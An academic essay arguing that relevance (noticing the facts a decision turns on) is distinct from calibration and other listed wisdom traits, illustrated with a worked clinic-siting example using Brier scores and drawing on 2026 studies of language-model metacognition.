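Their view suggests that, for any list of traits, a person can exercise each one well on the wrong considerations. Suppose a health ministry is planning rural clinics, and half the sites are on roads that flood. A clinic on one of these roads succeeds with probability 0.3, because patients and supplies often can't reach it, while a clinic anywhere else succeeds with probability 0.9. An adviser who never thinks about roads could still use all six metacognitive strategies that Johnson and colleagues describe.

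| Strategy | How the adviser shows it |
|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Admits to knowing little about local building costs |
| Epistemic deference | Accepts the architect's view of the foundations |
| Scenario flexibility | Plans for a strike and for a shortage of medicines |
| Context adaptability | Notes that these villages are poorer than those in the last project |
| Perspective seeking | Asks doctors, nurses and officials what they need |
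| Viewpoint balancing | Weighs the claims of two rival villages fairly |

The adviser can also be perfectly calibrated. Across all the sites, 60% of clinics succeed, so an adviser who gives every site a probability of 0.6 matches the overall frequency. A second adviser, who considers the roads and gives each site a probability of either 0.3 or 0.9, is perfectly calibrated too.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The first adviser's score is:

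0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

The second adviser scores 0.21 on the sites that flood and 0.09 on the others, which averages 0.15.

Suppose a successful clinic gains 10 points and a failed one loses 10, so building is worthwhile whenever the probability of success is above 0.5. The first adviser recommends building everywhere, which gains an average of 2 points per site (6 − 4). The second recommends building only on the dry roads. Those clinics gain an average of 8 points each (9 − 1) and the empty sites gain nothing, so the average over all sites is 4. Considering one more fact doubled the average gain, and checking the first adviser's calibration would not have revealed that the fact was missing.

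Researchers who study language models have noticed the same weakness in calibration. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers are wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes the reverse, a hypothetical person whose confidence always separates right answers from wrong ones but who still reports 99% confidence in the wrong ones.

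So the example shows that calibration is not enough. It is weaker evidence that perspective seeking is not enough, because an adviser who asked patients as well as officials would probably have heard about the floods. Perspective seeking doesn't guarantee that an adviser will notice the right fact, but it may make that more likely.

### Doesn't resolution already measure this?

A forecaster could reply that the two advisers differ in a way that statisticians have long measured. Resolution is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently, and the Brier score already includes it:

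Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how often clinics succeed overall, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both advisers have a calibration error of zero. The first has no resolution, because every site gets the same probability. The second's probabilities are always 0.3 away from the average of 0.6, so its resolution is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.24 gives 0.15. On this view, the ministry needs to score its advisers on resolution as well as calibration, rather than add a new trait called relevance.

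This is correct for the clinics as described. But the description already fixes which question the advisers must answer, what counts as success and what each outcome is worth. Suppose success means that the clinic is still open after a year. An adviser might predict this very accurately for every site and never ask whether a new clinic would take the only nurse from the next village. The forecasts would not reveal the omission. The ministry could add a question about nurses and score the answers, but only after someone had thought to ask it.

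Resolution can also improve without making the advice more useful. Suppose half the clinics on dry roads have a spare generator and always succeed, and the other half succeed 80% of the time. An adviser who knows about the generators gets a slightly better Brier score, 0.145 instead of 0.15. But both kinds of dry site are worth building on, so the recommendations are the same and the average is still 4.

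Selectivity measures how much a decision changes when a relevant fact is removed, which is closer to what the argument needs. If engineers raise one of the roads above the flood level, the second adviser changes the recommendation for that site and the first doesn't. But the tester has to know that the road matters. Resolution and selectivity both measure whether someone responds to a consideration that the tester has identified or built into the question, so neither can reveal one that the tester has also missed.

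### Isn't finding considerations part of good deliberation?

Johnson and colleagues could say that their account already covers the first adviser's mistake. Seeking information is one of the three functions they assign to metacognition, and an adviser who did it well would have found out about the roads. They also come close to naming relevance. They describe Daphne, the cardiologist, as assessing the relevance of a new strategy when she considers whether her patient's unusual situation makes her colleague's expertise less useful, and they count this as context adaptability.

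At least one prominent list includes relevance, under another name and as one of six items, which is a good objection to the claim that trait lists leave it out. But the list doesn't explain how people tell what is relevant. In another of the paper's examples, Ron, a political consultant, plans for a defeat by imagining that his candidate has already lost. The paper says he must check whether he has the relevant facts for his scenarios, which assumes that he can tell which facts those are.

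The objection is weaker against the way psychologists measure these traits. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tests of wisdom in AI could start from tests designed for people. In those tests, someone reads about a social dilemma and writes about what should happen next, and raters score the answer on criteria fixed in advance. Suppose the dilemma is where to put the clinics, and the first adviser writes, "I may be wrong about the costs, so I would ask the nurses and think about the next ten years." A rater could reasonably credit humility, seeking perspectives and taking a long view. To take marks off for the roads, the rater would need a criterion written for this case.

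Johnson and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty: they want tests to be as detailed as real situations, and raters to judge the reasoning as well as the result. Detail helps only if the description doesn't draw attention to the relevant fact. A case that mentions flooding in its first sentence would test whether the adviser can use that fact, but not whether they would have thought of flooding on their own.

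Being disposed to look for relevant considerations is different from being good at finding them. People may honestly report on a questionnaire that they usually seek out other views, but that doesn't show that they find the right considerations. Dennett's robot R1D1 searched diligently for implications and was still deducing them when the bomb went off. "Good deliberation" includes relevance only if it means finding the right considerations as well as searching diligently, and calling that ability deliberation doesn't make it any easier to explain or measure.

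### One more trait?

If researchers can score something, they can add it to a list. Li and colleagues' CORE-100 test already gives each language model a selectivity score. A ministry could list that score alongside scores for humility and calibration, which would make relevance one more trait on the list.

Someone who thinks relevance is special could accept the extra column but argue that the other columns depend on it. An ordinary list suggests that each trait adds something by itself. In the clinic example, perfect calibration was no help in choosing among the sites as long as the adviser ignored the roads.

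That is true, but the dependence goes both ways. Suppose two more advisers are too optimistic and add 0.3 to every probability, capped at 1.

| | Too optimistic | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the roads | Gives 0.9 everywhere, builds everywhere, averages 2 | Gives 0.6 everywhere, builds everywhere, averages 2 |
| Considers the roads | Gives 0.6 or 1, builds everywhere, averages 2 | Gives 0.3 or 0.9, builds only on dry roads, averages 4 |

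The ministry gains nothing if the adviser who ignores the roads becomes calibrated, or if the optimist starts considering the roads, since the optimist then thinks even the sites that flood are worth building on. It gains only from an adviser who is calibrated and considers the roads. The table therefore supports the view that wisdom's traits work together and that adding up separate scores would be misleading. It doesn't support ranking relevance above calibration. Both are necessary here, and a trait can be necessary without unifying the others.

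An adviser may also notice the right fact but fail at a later step in the decision by giving it too little weight, as the optimist does here. Wu and colleagues similarly found language models that remarked on a fatal flaw in a plan and carried on with it.

### The skilled manipulator

A confidence trickster can also be excellent at seeing what matters, but few people would call him wise. Suppose he notices that a widower has stopped answering his son's calls, and realises that nobody will now warn the old man about a bad investment. He has picked out the one fact on which his plan depends, and he would leave the widower alone if the son moved back in.

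Vervaeke and Ferraro recognize the general problem, saying that a person can use expertise for good or evil, whereas wisdom is "inherently virtuous". They try to build virtue into their account by distinguishing three dimensions of relevance. Pieces of information can be relevant to each other, they can be important to a person's goals, and a person can be relevant to other people. A wise person cares about being relevant to others, and wants to say and do things that help them live well.

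But this brings in a concern for others that the rest of their theory doesn't supply. The trickster matters greatly to his victim, so the theory needs the further claim that he matters in the wrong way. Imitating a wise person has the same limitation, since one has to know whom to admire. The trickster could get better at trickery by imagining how a more skilled trickster would see the widower.

The common wisdom model avoids this problem by listing moral aspirations separately. *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, a reply to the commentaries, keeps them as one of the model's two components. Separating them seems right, because a fact's relevance depends on the goal, and people who are good at finding relevant facts can have bad goals. Johnson and colleagues suggest that serving the common good is often the most effective approach even for a selfish person, for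 example when people deal with each other repeatedly or care about their reputations. But a trickster who leaves town after each fraud avoids both repeated dealings and a bad reputation. Johnson and colleagues also list as an open question whether people could use a wise AI for malicious ends.

Values affect what people notice, so an adviser who cares about the next village is more likely to think of its nurse. But values alone may not unify wisdom. The first adviser may care deeply about the patients and still build on the flooded road. Good values help an adviser understand what a clinic is for, but the adviser still has to find out what would stop it from working.

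Metacognition is a better rival, partly because there is some evidence for it. The preprint *Wisdom to give* reports that people's reflective habits tend to go together closely enough to be modeled as one underlying factor. People who scored higher on this factor donated more when real money was at stake, and were more likely to do things such as vote and volunteer. The pattern held across cultures and after the researchers controlled for trust and personality. It was strongest among people with more income and education, and among those who included strangers in their sense of self. These correlations connect the two halves of the common model, but they don't show that reflection makes people generous.

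Metacognition can also repair a failure of relevance. If three clinics fail, an adviser who monitors results will ask what they have in common and may discover the floods. The adviser still needs some sense of relevance to answer, because the clinics also share a roofing supplier, a paint colour and many other things. Someone can notice relevant facts without metacognition, as people do when they smell gas. Neither ability seems to include the other, and each makes the other more useful.

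### Necessary, distinct or unifying

People who say that relevance completes the list might mean that nobody can be wise without it, that it is an ability distinct from the traits already listed, or that it unifies those traits. Each claim needs different evidence.

Relevance is necessary for wisdom almost by definition. If a decision depends on a fact, someone who doesn't respond to that fact, or to anything correlated with it, can be right only by luck. Vervaeke and Ferraro note that it sounds natural to call someone wise but uneducated, and odd to call them wise but not at all insightful. To make the claim informative, researchers would have to identify the deciding fact before seeing what anyone decides. They could then look for people who score well on humility, perspective-taking and the other listed traits, get the case wrong, and get it right once somebody mentions the fact. Li and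 colleagues saw the last part of this pattern in Llama 4 Scout, which did much better when the prompt stated the constraint, but they didn't test humility or perspective-taking.

Relevance is distinct only if it varies independently of other abilities. Kilov and colleagues' results suggest that it does, since some models did worse than lay people at picking out morally relevant features but not at giving reasons or reaching conclusions. A model could certainly be well calibrated without being selective. On CORE-100, a model that always chose the cautious action would be right on exactly half of the questions. If it reported 50% confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated but have a selectivity of zero, like the adviser who gives every site 0.6.

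Several studies from 2026 have measured a quantity related to whether one occurs without the other in real models. This quantity, metacognitive sensitivity, is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) collects answers and stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions. Its main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 is perfect. If we apply the same calculation to the clinics, comparing those that succeed with those that fail, the adviser who ignores the roads scores 0.5 and the one who considers them scores 0.81.

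These studies show that a language model can be strong in one component of good judgment and weak in another. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* found that the least accurate model it tested had the most informative confidence relative to its accuracy. Training can also affect one component more than another. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), further training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because this training tends to reward confident answers.

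But sensitivity and selectivity are different, and good results on one don't establish anything about the other. A model could identify which of its answers about clinics are shaky without taking the roads into account. It could also respond correctly to every flooded road while failing to identify which of its other answers are doubtful.

Two findings also make it less likely that relevance is a single, separate ability. First, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) cites three statistical analyses in which a few underlying dimensions, and in some domains just one, could account for most of the correlation between models' scores on different tasks. If selectivity followed the same pattern, a model's selectivity score would mostly reflect its general capability. Second, the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes early evidence that a model may judge its own answers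 well in one domain and poorly in another. The ability to judge relevance may vary in the same way, since GPT-5.4 failed mainly on questions where an object had to be at the destination. That would fit badly with Vervaeke and Ferraro's view that wisdom applies to every part of life, and would make judging relevance look more like knowledge of particular subjects, such as roads, hearts or cars.

A direct test would measure selectivity, calibration, sensitivity and general accuracy in the same models, then check whether selectivity predicts good decisions on new problems after allowing for the other three. For example, researchers could ask each model for its confidence on every CORE-100 question. Ten models would be too few, because a measured correlation of 0.5 between selectivity and calibration would be compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.86. With 33 models, the range would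 be about 0.19 to 0.72, and somewhat wider in practice because models from the same company tend to resemble each other.

The claim that relevance unifies the traits has the least evidence so far, though it needs the most. Vervaeke and Ferraro predict that wise people will show a positive manifold, the pattern in intelligence research where people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. They expect this pattern among insight into problems, insight into other minds and foresight, and also between mindfulness and active open-mindedness. Their theory would have a serious problem if these abilities turned out to be unrelated.

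Finding the pattern would do little to confirm that relevance unifies the traits, however, because general intelligence could produce the same correlations. So could metacognition, which already has its own single factor in *Wisdom to give*. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to intervene, such as by training one group to notice what a decision depends on and another to monitor its own thinking, then comparing how much each improved on the traits that neither had practised. Language models would be convenient subjects, since researchers can train copies of the same model in different ways. Yang and colleagues did the first half of such an experiment when they trained a small model to ignore irrelevant sentences. If a model trained like that also became better calibrated and more willing to defer to experts, the case for relevance as the unifying trait would be much stronger.
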